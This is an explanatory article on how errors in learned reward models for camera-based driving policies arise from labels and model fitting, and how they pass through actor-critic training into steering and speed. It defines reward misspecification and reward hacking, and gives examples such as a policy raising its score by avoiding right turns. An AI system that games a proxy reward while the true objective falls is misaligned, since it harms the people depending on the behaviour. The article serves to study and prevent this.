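# Errors in learned reward models and their effect on driving policies trained by reinforcement learning

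## Reward, actor and critic in a driving system

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In a self-driving car, the program is a neural network called the policy, which takes in camera images and outputs steering and acceleration. The reward can come from a hand-written formula, such as one that subtracts points for collisions, or from another neural network called a reward model. The reward model takes in camera images and a driving action or planned path, and returns a score. Engineers train it on camera sequences that people or software have already scored.

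The reward model is the policy's only standard of good driving, so where the model gives bad driving a high score, training pushes the policy towards bad driving.

### Ten decisions a second

A car's policy might act ten times a second. At each step it receives a *state*, which consists of the current camera image and the car's speed and steering angle. It returns an *action*, such as steering three degrees left and accelerating gently. A tenth of a second later the policy receives a new state, and the training program records a *reward*, a single number for the step just taken.

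A camera image is only a partial observation of the state. It does not show what is behind a parked van or, in a single frame, how fast anything is moving. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) addressed the speed problem by giving their networks three successive frames at once.

One step's reward is a poor guide to driving. A car that accelerates towards a red light makes excellent progress for several seconds, and the bill comes afterwards. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the drive, in which later rewards usually count for less:

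return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 100 points and lies three seconds, or thirty steps, ahead. It lowers the present return by about 74 points with γ = 0.99, but by only about 4 with γ = 0.9. As a rule of thumb, the return mainly reflects rewards within the next 1/(1−γ) steps, which is ten seconds for γ = 0.99 and one second for γ = 0.9. Changing γ can therefore change which of two drives has the higher return, although engineers tend to treat it as a technical setting.

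### Actor and critic

The return depends on future rewards, so it is not known when the policy chooses an action. Actor-critic methods therefore train two networks together. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* estimates the return if the car takes a given action in a given state and follows the policy afterwards. This estimate is usually written Q(s, a).

How can a network learn to predict a sum that is not yet complete? It uses the fact that successive estimates ought to agree:

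Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. Suppose the critic's estimate for the current step is 8.0, the reward is 0.5, and the estimate for the next step is 7.0. With γ = 0.9 the right-hand side is 6.8, so training lowers the first estimate towards 6.8. Over many such corrections, the penalty for a collision lowers the estimates for earlier and earlier steps before it.

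The actor's only feedback on its driving is the slope of the critic's estimates, which is how they change as the action changes. If the critic rates three degrees of left steering at 6.8 and four degrees at 7.1, the update shifts the actor towards four degrees.

In the terms used above, the reward model scores what the car is doing now, while the critic estimates the discounted sum of such scores still to come. The two are easy to confuse, and the literature does not always separate them. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts "learned critics" among the sources of reward. The critic also makes its own errors. Lillicrap and colleagues found that their critic's estimates matched the actual returns well on simple tasks and less well on hard ones, although the policies often still drove or moved well.

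Three actor-critic algorithms recur in driving research. Lillicrap and colleagues introduced DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which learns from a store of past experience. Its actor returns exactly one action for each state and is trained by following the critic's gradient toward actions with higher estimated value. SAC (soft actor-critic) also reuses past experience, but its actor returns a probability distribution over actions, and the training objective includes a bonus for keeping that distribution wide. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate. PPO (proximal policy optimization) tries out actions with the current policy and raises the probability of those that turn out better than the critic's estimate. It removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 10 or 20 per cent in one round.

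Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed around 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. More than 80 per cent relied on model-free methods, such as DDPG, SAC and PPO, which learn from experience without first building a model of how traffic will move. PPO and SAC now dominate research on planning a car's motion, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025).

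### Steering commands and planned paths

A policy can output steering and acceleration for the next tenth of a second, or a trajectory for the next few seconds that a conventional controller then follows. The term *continuous control* covers both, because both outputs are lists of real numbers that training can adjust by arbitrarily small amounts. Direct controls take two numbers, while a trajectory of eight points on the road, with two coordinates each, takes sixteen. In both cases, a small error in the slope of the score shifts the output slightly in the wrong direction, and the next update can shift it further.

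Dividing each number in the action into a few fixed settings and scoring every combination avoids this only when there are few numbers. With 21 settings each for steering and acceleration, there are 441 actions, which is feasible. With 21 settings for each of sixteen coordinates, there are more than 10²¹. Lillicrap and colleagues gave the example of a robot arm with seven joints, where only three settings per joint already give 2,187 combinations and fine control needs far more settings.

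Li and colleagues observe that direct controls let the policy command the car most precisely but also make it more sensitive to sensor noise and to the design of the reward. A planned trajectory is easier to check for safety and smoothness before the car executes it, but long lists of coordinates are hard to optimise. Some recent policies avoid this problem by writing out the trajectory as a string of discrete tokens, much as a language model writes words. Their results are still relevant to reward models, but they do not show how an actor follows a gradient.

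### A reward without a reward model

A driving policy can be trained without a learned reward. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a real car to follow a lane using its forward speed as the reward. The car was a Renault Twizy, an electric two-seater, with one forward-facing camera. A safety driver took control whenever the car left its lane and could not recover. This ended the episode, so the policy collected more reward by driving further without help. The policy controlled steering and a target speed, and the team trained it with DDPG from random starting weights. In simulation they had also tried discrete actions, which made the driving jerky.

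The test route was 250 metres of private road. A policy that drove straight at constant speed needed 11 interventions to cover it. The policy that learned from raw images needed one intervention after 35 training episodes, or 37 minutes. A variant that first compressed each image into a short list of numbers needed none after 11 episodes, or 15 minutes. These figures come from the best run of each kind on a single road, so they show that the method can work but give little evidence of how reliable it is.

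The reward needed no learned model because the car could measure everything in it. The vehicle supplied its speed, and the control system registered when the driver took over. The signal still needed human judgement because episodes sometimes ended for reasons unrelated to bad driving, typically when someone else wanted to use the road. The team then had to discard the episode and restore the network to its earlier state.

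Kendall and colleagues acknowledged that their reward contains no destination and that a policy might raise its score by avoiding difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain. They also noted that the better the car drives, the less often anyone intervenes, so the training signal fades just as the remaining faults become subtle. The discount factor was 0.9 at ten steps a second, so rewards more than a second or two ahead hardly counted towards the return. That horizon is long enough for staying in a lane at under 10 km/h but far too short for approaching a junction.

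### Why engineers learn a reward

Hand-written rewards work fairly well in a simulator. It holds the exact position of every car, kerb and pedestrian, so a few lines of code can count collisions and measure progress. Recorded camera footage doesn't include these positions, so someone has to work out from the pixels whether the gap to a cyclist was wide enough.

Even exact positions would not be enough to judge every driving decision. They would not show whether a lane change was legal given the road markings and a sign partly hidden by a tree, or whether the car let a bus out at a sensible moment or hesitated until the bus driver gave up. Yang and colleagues object that fixed rules often miss whether a lane change is natural or a yield well timed.

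*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no established standard for comfort, even though a car can measure its own acceleration. The prevailing industry standard evaluates vibrations that reach the passenger's spine and depends on the passenger's age and height, so it is of little use for a car that may be empty. Nine of the reviewed publications left comfort out of the reward. Two others penalised hard braking, and the review notes that this penalty can work against safety.

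*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that treatments of reinforcement learning often take the reward function as given, though in practice the correct one is rarely clear. One response is to collect scored examples and let a network learn the pattern, so that engineers don't have to write down what makes a yield well timed. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) argues that manual reward design is laborious and error-prone, and favors scoring camera images with a vision-language model, a network that relates pictures to text. *DriveReward* (2026) adds learned scores for legality and for following navigation commands to a rule-based driving score. Engineers who use learned rewards must still define good driving, but they do so through labels instead of a formula.

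### Where reinforcement learning stands in current systems

Few teams now train a driving network from random weights, as Kendall and colleagues did. In end-to-end driving, where one network maps sensor images directly to a trajectory or to controls, training usually begins with imitation of recorded human driving, followed by reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues explain that imitation is not enough because small errors accumulate once the car's own actions determine its next situation, and because recordings of good drivers contain few recoveries from bad positions. In *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) also consider reinforcement learning useful for refining a policy, but warn that developers often compress safety, comfort, efficiency and compliance into a single number. The policy in *CLEAR* (2026) first learned from about 3.1 million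 samples in open loop, where its outputs did not affect what came next. It then learned from 100 million samples in closed loop, driving in CARLA for roughly six days under a hand-written reward for completing the route. Many methods also penalise the policy for straying from a *reference policy*, usually the one produced by imitation.

The most common algorithm at this stage, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has no critic. It samples several plans for the same scene and compares each plan's score with the group's average. Yang and colleagues report that PPO and other actor-critic methods are a natural choice when a learned reward model or critic is available, but they cite only a couple of driving systems of that type. Few experiments therefore combine a camera-based reward model, an actor-critic learner and an independent check on the driving, so much of what follows draws on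 studies with one or two of the three.

### Two ways for a score to be wrong

Call the score that would express what people want from the driving the *true reward*, and the score the policy actually trains on the *proxy reward*. Nobody can compute the true reward directly; experiments use some independent measure of driving in its place. When the proxy is a reward model, its distance from the true reward has two parts:

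output − true reward = (output − label) + (label − true reward)

The first bracketed term is *estimation error*. Suppose a planned path passes half a metre from a cyclist in low evening sun. The path is correctly labelled 0.1 out of 1, but the reward model returns 0.8 because glare hides the cyclist in the image. Engineers can find such an error by comparing the model's outputs with labels held out of training, and training on more footage of cyclists against the sun may fix it.

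The second bracket is *specification error*. Suppose the scoring rule deducts points for sharp deceleration to keep the ride comfortable. When a child runs into the road, an emergency stop gets a label of 0.3, and a smooth slowdown that misses the child by a hand's width gets 0.7. A reward model that reproduces both labels perfectly has zero estimation error but still scores the wrong plan higher. Training it on more footage labelled under the same rule would only reinforce that ranking.

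*Learning to Drive in a Day* shows that specification error can occur without a neural network computing the reward. Its reward involved hardly any estimation, yet a car that avoids right turns could score well on it.

Some errors do no damage, such as rating every plan 0.1 too high, which leaves the order of the plans unchanged. *Reward misspecification* is a difference between proxy and true reward that changes which driving ranks highest, whichever bracket the difference comes from. *Reward hacking* occurs when training on a misspecified reward raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls.

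Errors of either type reach the driving policy through the same steps. People or software label camera sequences, and engineers fit the reward model to the labels. During policy training, the reward model scores the policy's actions or plans, the critic learns to predict the discounted sum of those scores, and the actor shifts its steering and speed towards choices the critic rates higher. The car then drives differently, so its cameras record different scenes, and the reward model has to score scenes that may be unlike any in the labelled footage.

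## Labelling camera sequences and fitting the reward model

Engineers can take a reward model's training labels from a simulator, a rater, a safety driver, another neural network or an electrode on someone's scalp. Each source introduces its own errors, which the reward model learns.

### Scores computed by rules

Rules produce the cheapest labels. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real traffic, comes with a map and the positions of other road users as well as the camera images. Its simulator moves the car along a candidate path, typically four seconds long, while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. It then checks the result against a list of rules. The benchmark's original score, PDMS (Predictive Driver Model Score), combines five checks:

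PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a serious collision and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area, and either failure makes the whole score 0. The other terms measure progress (EP), the time left before a possible collision (TTC) and comfort (C). A plan scores 10/12, or 0.83, if it avoids both failures, makes 60 per cent of the possible progress and gets full marks for TTC and comfort. An extended version, EPDMS, adds checks for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, and splits comfort into two measures.

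Fitting a network to these labels is ordinary supervised learning. For a graded score such as progress, the usual loss is the squared difference: an output of 0.6 against a label of 0.8 costs 0.04. For a yes-or-no score, it is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is the label, 0 or 1, and p is the network's output, read as a probability. If the network gives a plan a 0.8 chance of staying on the road, the loss is 0.22 when the plan does stay on the road and 1.61 when it doesn't.

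Rule-based labels are consistent, since the same path in the same scene always gets the same score, but they are not necessarily correct. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, checked this by scoring the trained human drivers whose journeys NAVSIM contains. On the test recordings, the humans averaged 0.90 on EPDMS, with 0.87 for both lane keeping and progress.

Humans do drive badly at times, so their lower scores don't prove that the rules are wrong, but when Song and colleagues looked at the low-scoring scenes, they often found sensible driving. The lane-keeping score drops to 0 if the car is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, even if the driver is going round a stopped van. The progress score divides the distance the car covered by the distance a rule-based planner would have covered, and the planner has no access to the visual cues that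 make a human slow down. Marking drivers down for such caution is a specification error, and it is in the labels before anyone trains a network.

A second problem is that the human drivers in the same figures averaged 1.00 for collisions, drivable area and time to collision. A reward model fitted only to their journeys could output 1 for every plan and have almost no loss, having learned nothing about crashes. Engineers therefore use the simulator to score paths that nobody drove. *DreamerAD* (2026), for example, starts from 8,192 possible paths, keeps those near the human one, and selects 256 at evenly spaced sideways distances from it. The simulator can score all of them, but it can't show how a following driver would have reacted, because that driver's movements are replayed from a recording.

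### Choosing between two plans

An absolute score such as 0.83 looks more precise than it is. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that networks fitted to such scores can be noisy and can miss which of two similar plans is better. It adds preference labels to the scores, but derives those labels from the same offline evaluator's scores, so any error in the evaluator carries over to them.

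The alternative is to show people two plans for the same scene and ask which they prefer. The standard way to turn their answers into a reward is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each plan a score R and assumes that the difference in scores determines how often people choose one over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives plan A a score of 1.2 and plan B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula predicts that people choose A 69 per cent of the time. The loss is again binary cross-entropy, with this probability as p. It is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B. Training widens the gap between the scores slightly in the first case and narrows it in the second, where the gradient is more than twice as large.

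The formula depends only on the difference between the two plans' scores. When both plans always come from the same scene, adding 5 to every score in that scene leaves the loss unchanged. This is harmless when the task is to pick the best plan for one scene, but a return adds up scores from many scenes, and the labels don't determine how scores from different scenes compare.

Second, the gap between two plans' scores reflects how reliably people choose one over the other, not how much better it is. If 99 out of 100 raters prefer a smooth stop to a slightly jerky one, the best-fitting gap is 4.6. If only 60 out of 100 notice that a plan passes too close to a child half hidden by a parked car, the gap is 0.4. The reward model would then penalise the jerky stop about eleven times as much as passing too close to the child.

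Song and colleagues built 5,730 preference pairs from scenes where they expected people to disagree with the rules. In the first type of pair, one path kept to its lane and the other left it but made more progress. In the second, the human had driven slowly and the alternative went noticeably further. The paper's main author labelled all 1,166 test pairs and discarded those too ambiguous to judge. Using one annotator keeps the standard consistent, but it leaves unknown how often a second expert would have disagreed.

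To save time, the team did not label the 4,564 training pairs by hand. For the lane-keeping pairs, they assumed that the human path was better, which was true for 91.7 per cent of such pairs in the test set. For the progress pairs, they used OpenAI's large language model GPT-5, and its labels matched the annotator's 82 per cent of the time. If the training pairs resemble the test pairs, about one training label in eight is wrong by the annotator's standard.

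Song and colleagues then fine-tuned a vision-language model on these pairs, and it agreed with the annotator on 76 per cent of the test set. Always choosing the human path would have scored 78 per cent, although the model isn't told which path that is.

### Ratings, takeovers and brain signals

People can also give each plan a numerical score. Song and colleagues describe the Rater Feedback Score, in which experts score three reference paths for a scene and a new plan takes its score from the closest one. They object that the labels are expensive and that, without a published rubric, the difference between a 7 and an 8 is unclear. When raters disagree, a model trained with squared error learns the average of their scores. If one rater gives a tight overtaking manoeuvre 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, the model's best output is 0.6, which matches neither rater's judgement.

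Labelling driving from takeovers requires no separate rating session, because the car registers when the safety driver grabs the wheel. An engineer can label the few seconds before each takeover as bad driving and fit a network to the labels with binary cross-entropy. Choosing how many seconds to label is difficult, because the mistake that forced the takeover may have been a lane choice ten seconds earlier, while the braking in the last second may have been good. Kendall and colleagues found that drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to the car's behaviour. The absence of a takeover doesn't necessarily mean that the driver approved of the driving.

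Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, took labels from brain activity instead of asking people for them. They recorded the brain activity of volunteers driving in a virtual-reality version of CARLA, behind a car that braked without warning. They analysed data from 20 of the 32 volunteers and excluded the rest because of motion sickness or inattention. An unexpected event tends to produce a peak in the brain's electrical activity 300 to 500 milliseconds later, and the team labelled each braking event by whether this peak was high or low. They then trained a small network to predict the label from sequences of camera-view images in which colours mark the type of each object. The network was right 82 per cent of the time, on data divided roughly evenly between high and low.

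During policy training, the team subtracted the predicted probability of a high peak from the reward, alongside hand-written penalties for collisions and for standing still. The peak tends to grow with surprise and mental effort, neither of which is the same as bad driving. A driver who reacts very well to a sudden stop may well produce a large peak. Because the prediction depends only on the images, a scene receives the same penalty whether the car is braking or accelerating into it, and the policy can lower the penalty only by avoiding such scenes.

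This is still one of the few experiments that combine a camera-view reward model, an actor-critic learner with continuous throttle and brake, and a separate measure of driving. In the emergency-braking task, the policy averaged 79 out of 100 on CARLA's driving score, and a policy trained on a Bradley-Terry reward averaged 66. For the Bradley-Terry reward, three people answered 2,000 questions about pairs of two-second clips, with "cannot tell" allowed as an answer. This took about ten hours. The scores had spreads of ±31 and ±39 across five training runs, so the difference is weak evidence about which labels are better.

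### DriveReward: seven scores from one camera

*DriveReward* combines rules with the judgement of a large vision-language model. For each recorded moment, the team collected candidate paths, which were the path the human driver took, stored paths that suited the car's current motion, and paths from existing planners. They included planners because planners make different mistakes from people and a reward model has to grade planners. Many of the added paths are *counterfactual*, meaning they show what would have happened had the car run off the road or changed lanes into another vehicle. The paper gives the dataset's size as 200,000 samples in one place and 300,000 in another.

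Each path receives seven scores. Five are the NAVSIM rule-based scores that make up PDMS. A sixth, command following, is also rule-based, and is 0 if the path's endpoint is too far to either side of the human path's endpoint. This penalizes a car that drives straight on when the route turns right. It may also penalize a car that takes the correct turn more slowly, since after a few seconds that car hasn't moved as far to the side. About 30 per cent of the paths score 0.

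The seventh score, legality, came from Alibaba's vision-language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rather than from a rule. The team gave the model the front camera image with the path drawn on it in green. Red dots marked collisions, magenta dots marked places where the path left the road, and boxes outlined the vehicles and road edges involved. The model assigned 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line, and 1 otherwise. It also explained the other scores, which it had received in advance, so its explanations are rationalisations of known answers rather than independent assessments.

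The reward model is much smaller, with about one billion parameters. It receives the front image without drawings, the car's speed and acceleration, the navigation command, and the path as a list of coordinates. It generates its reasoning and then the scores, one token at a time, so the main loss is cross-entropy over tokens. At each position, training raises the probability of the token in the labelled answer. A second loss pushes some of the network's internal features towards those of a model trained to recover three-dimensional geometry.

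The team tested the result on 5,000 samples from NAVSIM's test recordings. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for progress, where it gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1. The first six models are *zero-shot*, meaning they were not trained on the DriveReward labels.

| Model | Collisions | Drivable area | Command | Legality | Progress error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, 2 billion parameters | 29.6 | 61.4 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 0.62 |
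| InternVL3, 8 billion | 64.2 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 69.3 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 60.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 | 59.3 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 58.8 | 62.4 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 30.3 | 59.3 | 74.4 | 80.6 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 59.9 | 61.5 | 80.1 | 78.8 | 0.60 |
| InternVL3, 1 billion, fine-tuned | 72.2 | 75.6 | 95.5 | 92.2 | 0.34 |
| DriveReward, 1 billion | 80.6 | 81.2 | 99.9 | 97.6 | 0.23 |

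Training on the labels clearly helps, and it helps more than using a larger model. *DriveReward*'s table shows the larger Qwen3 model doing slightly worse than the smaller one on collisions and drivable area, which contradicts the paper's claim that larger zero-shot models consistently do better. Removing the written reasoning from the training data lowered accuracy on collisions to 71.3 per cent and raised the error on progress to 0.42.

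For a reward, though, 80.6 per cent accuracy on collisions is not high. The collision and drivable-area scores multiply everything else in PDMS, so one wrong answer can give a good plan a score of zero or let a terrible plan score well. If errors in the two scores were independent, both scores would be right for only about 65 per cent of paths.

The 97.6 per cent for legality looks far better but is harder to interpret, because it measures agreement with Qwen3.5's labels. If Qwen3.5 misreads a traffic light in low sun, a reward model that repeats the misreading counts as correct. The best zero-shot results on legality come from two smaller Qwen3.5 models, possibly because they share some of the larger model's tendencies.

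Legality violations are also rare in the data. If 3 per cent of the test paths contained one, a model that classified every path as legal would be 97 per cent accurate but would detect no violations. Engineers need to know the share of violations that the model detects, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

Comfort is an extreme case of the same shortage. Nearly every path in the dataset has a comfort score of 1, so the team left comfort out of the benchmark as uninformative. It is still one of the seven outputs and one of the terms in the predicted PDMS. A network can fit these labels by always predicting 1, and it would then keep predicting 1 even if the policy started to brake and swerve harshly.

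Some errors arise because the reward model gets only one image of the road ahead, while NAVSIM's rules check for collisions using the positions of vehicles all around the car. Suppose 100 scenes look alike from the front, each with a plan to move into the left lane, and in ten of them another car is alongside. The labels are 0 in those ten and 1 in the other ninety, but the network cannot distinguish the two groups from the images. The output with the lowest loss is 0.9 for all 100, which favours the lane change every time. More footage from the same camera would only bring the network's output closer to 0.9. *DriveReward* acknowledges the single camera as a limitation and proposes adding other views and sensors.

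### IRL-VLA: one output for each sub-score

Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025), mostly from Bosch, wanted to replace NAVSIM's simulator with a network fast enough to score plans throughout policy training. Their network, which *IRL-VLA* calls a reward world model, combines images from several cameras into a map of features seen from above. It then looks up the features at each point along the planned path and passes them to eight small output networks, each predicting one sub-score.

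The team chose a loss to suit each output's label. They used squared error for progress, which is a number between 0 and 1, and binary cross-entropy for the yes-or-no scores, which are drivable area, traffic lights, time to collision, lane keeping and one form of comfort. Collisions and driving direction can also score 0.5, for less serious faults, so the team treated each as a choice among three classes. Separate outputs make errors easier to find than a single total would, because an engineer can check whether the network is poor at traffic lights or at lane keeping.

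Jiang and colleagues varied the paths in three ways to get enough examples of bad driving. First, they saved and scored the half-finished paths from their planner, a diffusion model that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path. These half-finished paths have the advantage of resembling what the planner produces when it goes wrong. Second, they grouped human paths into between 32 and 8,192 clusters and sampled from them. Third, they started the simulated car from several positions in each scene.

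EPDMS has nine sub-scores, but the network predicts only eight. The team left out extended comfort because it requires two simulations for each scene. The missing label introduces an error into the reward, because a policy trained on that reward gets no signal about extended comfort, although the benchmark score includes it.

The way the sub-scores combine introduces another error, which can make the reward favour the wrong plan even when all eight sub-scores are exactly right. EPDMS multiplies its penalty terms, so a plan that leaves the road scores 0. The reward formula that Jiang and colleagues give is instead a weighted sum of all eight sub-scores. Assuming equal weights for simplicity, a plan that leaves the road but is otherwise perfect gets 7/8, or 0.88, while a plan that stays on the road but makes no progress and drifts out of its lane gets 6/8, or 0.75. The sum therefore favours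 the plan that leaves the road, which EPDMS would rank last.

Jiang and colleagues do not report the reward model's accuracy on held-out scenes, so its error rate is unknown. Their evidence that it works is the performance of policies trained on it. The reward model's network is designed like the policy's, so the two might well misread the same images.

### When the labeller doesn't judge as assumed

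In IRL-VLA, Jiang and colleagues fit their network to scores that a simulator has already computed. Despite its name, IRL-VLA makes little use of *inverse reinforcement learning* in the usual sense, which is inferring a reward from someone's behaviour. For example, if drivers keep slowing down near schools, they presumably value something that slowing down achieves.

Inferring a reward from human behaviour requires a model of how people act on what they want. The most common one, *Boltzmann rationality*, assumes that people usually choose the better action and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the return it leads to and a higher β means fewer mistakes. The Bradley-Terry model applies the same idea to a choice between two plans. Real labellers deviate from this pattern, which raises the question of how much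 damage the deviations do.

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 driving scenarios in which a car can't avoid a collision and must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Two college students compared pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethical one, and the team fitted a Bradley-Terry reward to their choices. A policy trained mainly on this reward chose the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties in 42.5 per cent of the test cases, compared with 90.3 per cent for a policy trained directly on the environment's reward.

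Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the students had rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction instead of minimising casualties. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a general reluctance to intervene doesn't explain why the policy swerved right but never left, even though swerving left was correct in half the scenarios. The paper also describes the reward model as overfitted to noise in the preferences. There were two raters and no record of how often they agreed, so the experiment can't distinguish a wrong assumption about the raters from too little data. The experiment also used lists of numbers instead of camera images.

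*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives two more general, theoretical answers. The first is negative. For any set of recorded continuous actions, it is possible to construct a human whose behaviour is almost identical to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The constructed human departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which would be an extraordinary coincidence in real data.

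They then prove a reassuring result under two conditions. One is that a single set of reward parameters fits the data best. The other, *strong log-concavity*, roughly requires that an action which becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises never becomes attractive again. Under these conditions:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

The error in the human model is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over the situations the human encounters. The constant c measures how strongly the second condition holds. With a model error of 0.01, the bound is 0.04 if c is 0.5, but 2 if c is 0.01. For any fixed c, halving the model error halves the bound.

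Experiments by Hong and colleagues support this. They simulated short-sighted people and people with mistaken beliefs about how their actions affect the world, first in small grid worlds and then in a game about landing a spacecraft. They also recorded ten real players of the game. In each case, a more accurate model of the human gave a more accurate reward. But the only unknown in the landing game's reward was the horizontal position of the landing pad.

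A driving reward is less likely to meet the conditions. A driver behind a lorry who places little value on saving time stays in her lane. If she values it more, she moves left to overtake, and if she values it more still, she might stay in her lane and squeeze past on the inside. Staying in lane becomes less attractive and then more so as the value of time increases, which violates the second condition. A neural network also violates the first, because swapping two of its internal units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the outputs.

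Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, raise both conditions as objections and add a third. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward parameters, but two rewards can be close by that measure and still favour different behaviour. For example, a reward of 0.01 for stopping at a red light and −0.01 for running it is numerically close to a reward with the signs reversed, but the two favour opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. By that measure, very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

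Their measure is more relevant to driving, because a policy trained on a reward responds to how that reward ranks behaviour. But their results describe worst cases for finite sets of states and actions, and don't show how often real labellers cause such errors. Hong and colleagues' experiments suggest that the ordinary case may be milder, at least when the reward is simple.

The assumed discount factor deserves particular suspicion, because engineers often pick it more or less arbitrarily and none of the standard models of how people choose is robust to a wrong value. Skalse and Abate proved this lack of robustness in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and summarise their results in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023). They also found that Boltzmann rationality is robust to at least moderate deviations in how people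 choose, whereas the assumption that people always act optimally is robust to very few.

Hong and colleagues give a bound on the error in the human model for this case, in problems with finitely many states and actions. The bound grows in proportion to the error in the discount factor, but it is so loose that it rules out almost nothing. If the human's discount factor is 0.98 and the engineer assumes 0.99, the bound is 100 times the number of actions times the largest possible reward.

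For example, a careful driver lifts off the accelerator eight seconds before a red light because she is anticipating the stop. Suppose an engineer infers her reward using a discount factor of 0.9 at ten steps a second, which gives a horizon of about one second. The red light is then too far away to explain why she slows down, and the simplest remaining explanation is a reward for driving slowly.

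## How a reward error reaches steering and speed

The reward model's output equals the true reward r plus an error e, which includes estimation and specification error. When the reward model returns 0.8 for the half-metre pass, whose true reward is 0.1, e is 0.7. This error affects steering and speed through the critic.

### Climbing the true reward and the error together

A policy's learned return is its true return plus the discounted sum of the reward errors at each step. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, express returns through the *occupancy measure*, the discounted frequency with which a policy takes each action in each state. The policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies. Adding an error e to the reward therefore adds the sum of e, weighted by the same frequencies, to the expected return.

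For a fixed policy, the critic's estimates split in the same way:

Qᵣ₊ₑ(s, a) = Qᵣ(s, a) + Qₑ(s, a)

Qₑ is what a critic would learn if engineers trained it on e alone, so it estimates the reward model's future errors. Even a critic with no faults is therefore wrong by Qₑ. Suppose the close pass is two seconds, or twenty steps, ahead, and the reward model is right about everything else. The error of 0.7 raises the critic's present estimate by 0.57 if γ = 0.99, but by only 0.09 if γ = 0.9. An error about one moment thus changes how the critic rates the speed and lane position that lead up to it.

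For an actor that returns exactly one action per state, as in DDPG, *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the policy gradient as an average over states of two factors multiplied together:

(effect of the actor's weights on the action) × (slope of Q as the action changes)

Since Q is a sum, its slope is a sum too, and so is the whole gradient:

policy gradient = part that climbs Qᵣ + part that climbs Qₑ

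Suppose one more degree of left steering raises Qᵣ by 0.3 and lowers Qₑ by 0.5. The critic's estimate falls by 0.2, so the update makes the actor steer further right, although steering left would have been better. Early in training, the part of the update that comes from Qᵣ is often large, because a poor driver has a lot to gain from staying on the road. That part shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the best driving under the true reward, but the part from Qₑ may not, so the policy can keep changing.

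The states in this average can come from another policy's driving. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, an actor that always returns the same action in a given state doesn't explore, so its training data has to come from a noisier policy. The split still holds, but reward errors on swerves that the finished policy would never make also affect its weights.

PPO and GRPO compare sampled actions instead of following the slope of Q, so the effect of e depends on how much e differs between those actions.

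### The worst case

How much can a small error cost? Suppose that e is never larger than ε in either direction. The discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), so the errors can change any policy's return by at most ε/(1−γ). Let *best* be the policy with the highest true return and *trained* the policy with the highest learned return. Then:

- learned return of *best* ≥ true return of *best* − ε/(1−γ)
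- learned return of *trained* ≥ learned return of *best*
- true return of *trained* ≥ learned return of *trained* − ε/(1−γ)

Putting the lines together gives

true return of *trained* ≥ true return of *best* − 2ε/(1−γ)

If the learned reward is wrong by at most ε = 0.05 at each step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the loss in return can reach 10. With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so an error of at most 5 per cent of the reward range at each step can reduce the return by 10 per cent of its maximum.

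A policy can lose this much. Suppose one road earns a true reward of 0.55 per step and another earns 0.45. If the reward model scores the better road 0.05 too low and the worse one 0.05 too high, both score 0.50. A policy that happens to pick the worse road still maximises its learned return, but it loses 0.1 of true reward at every step, or 10 in all.

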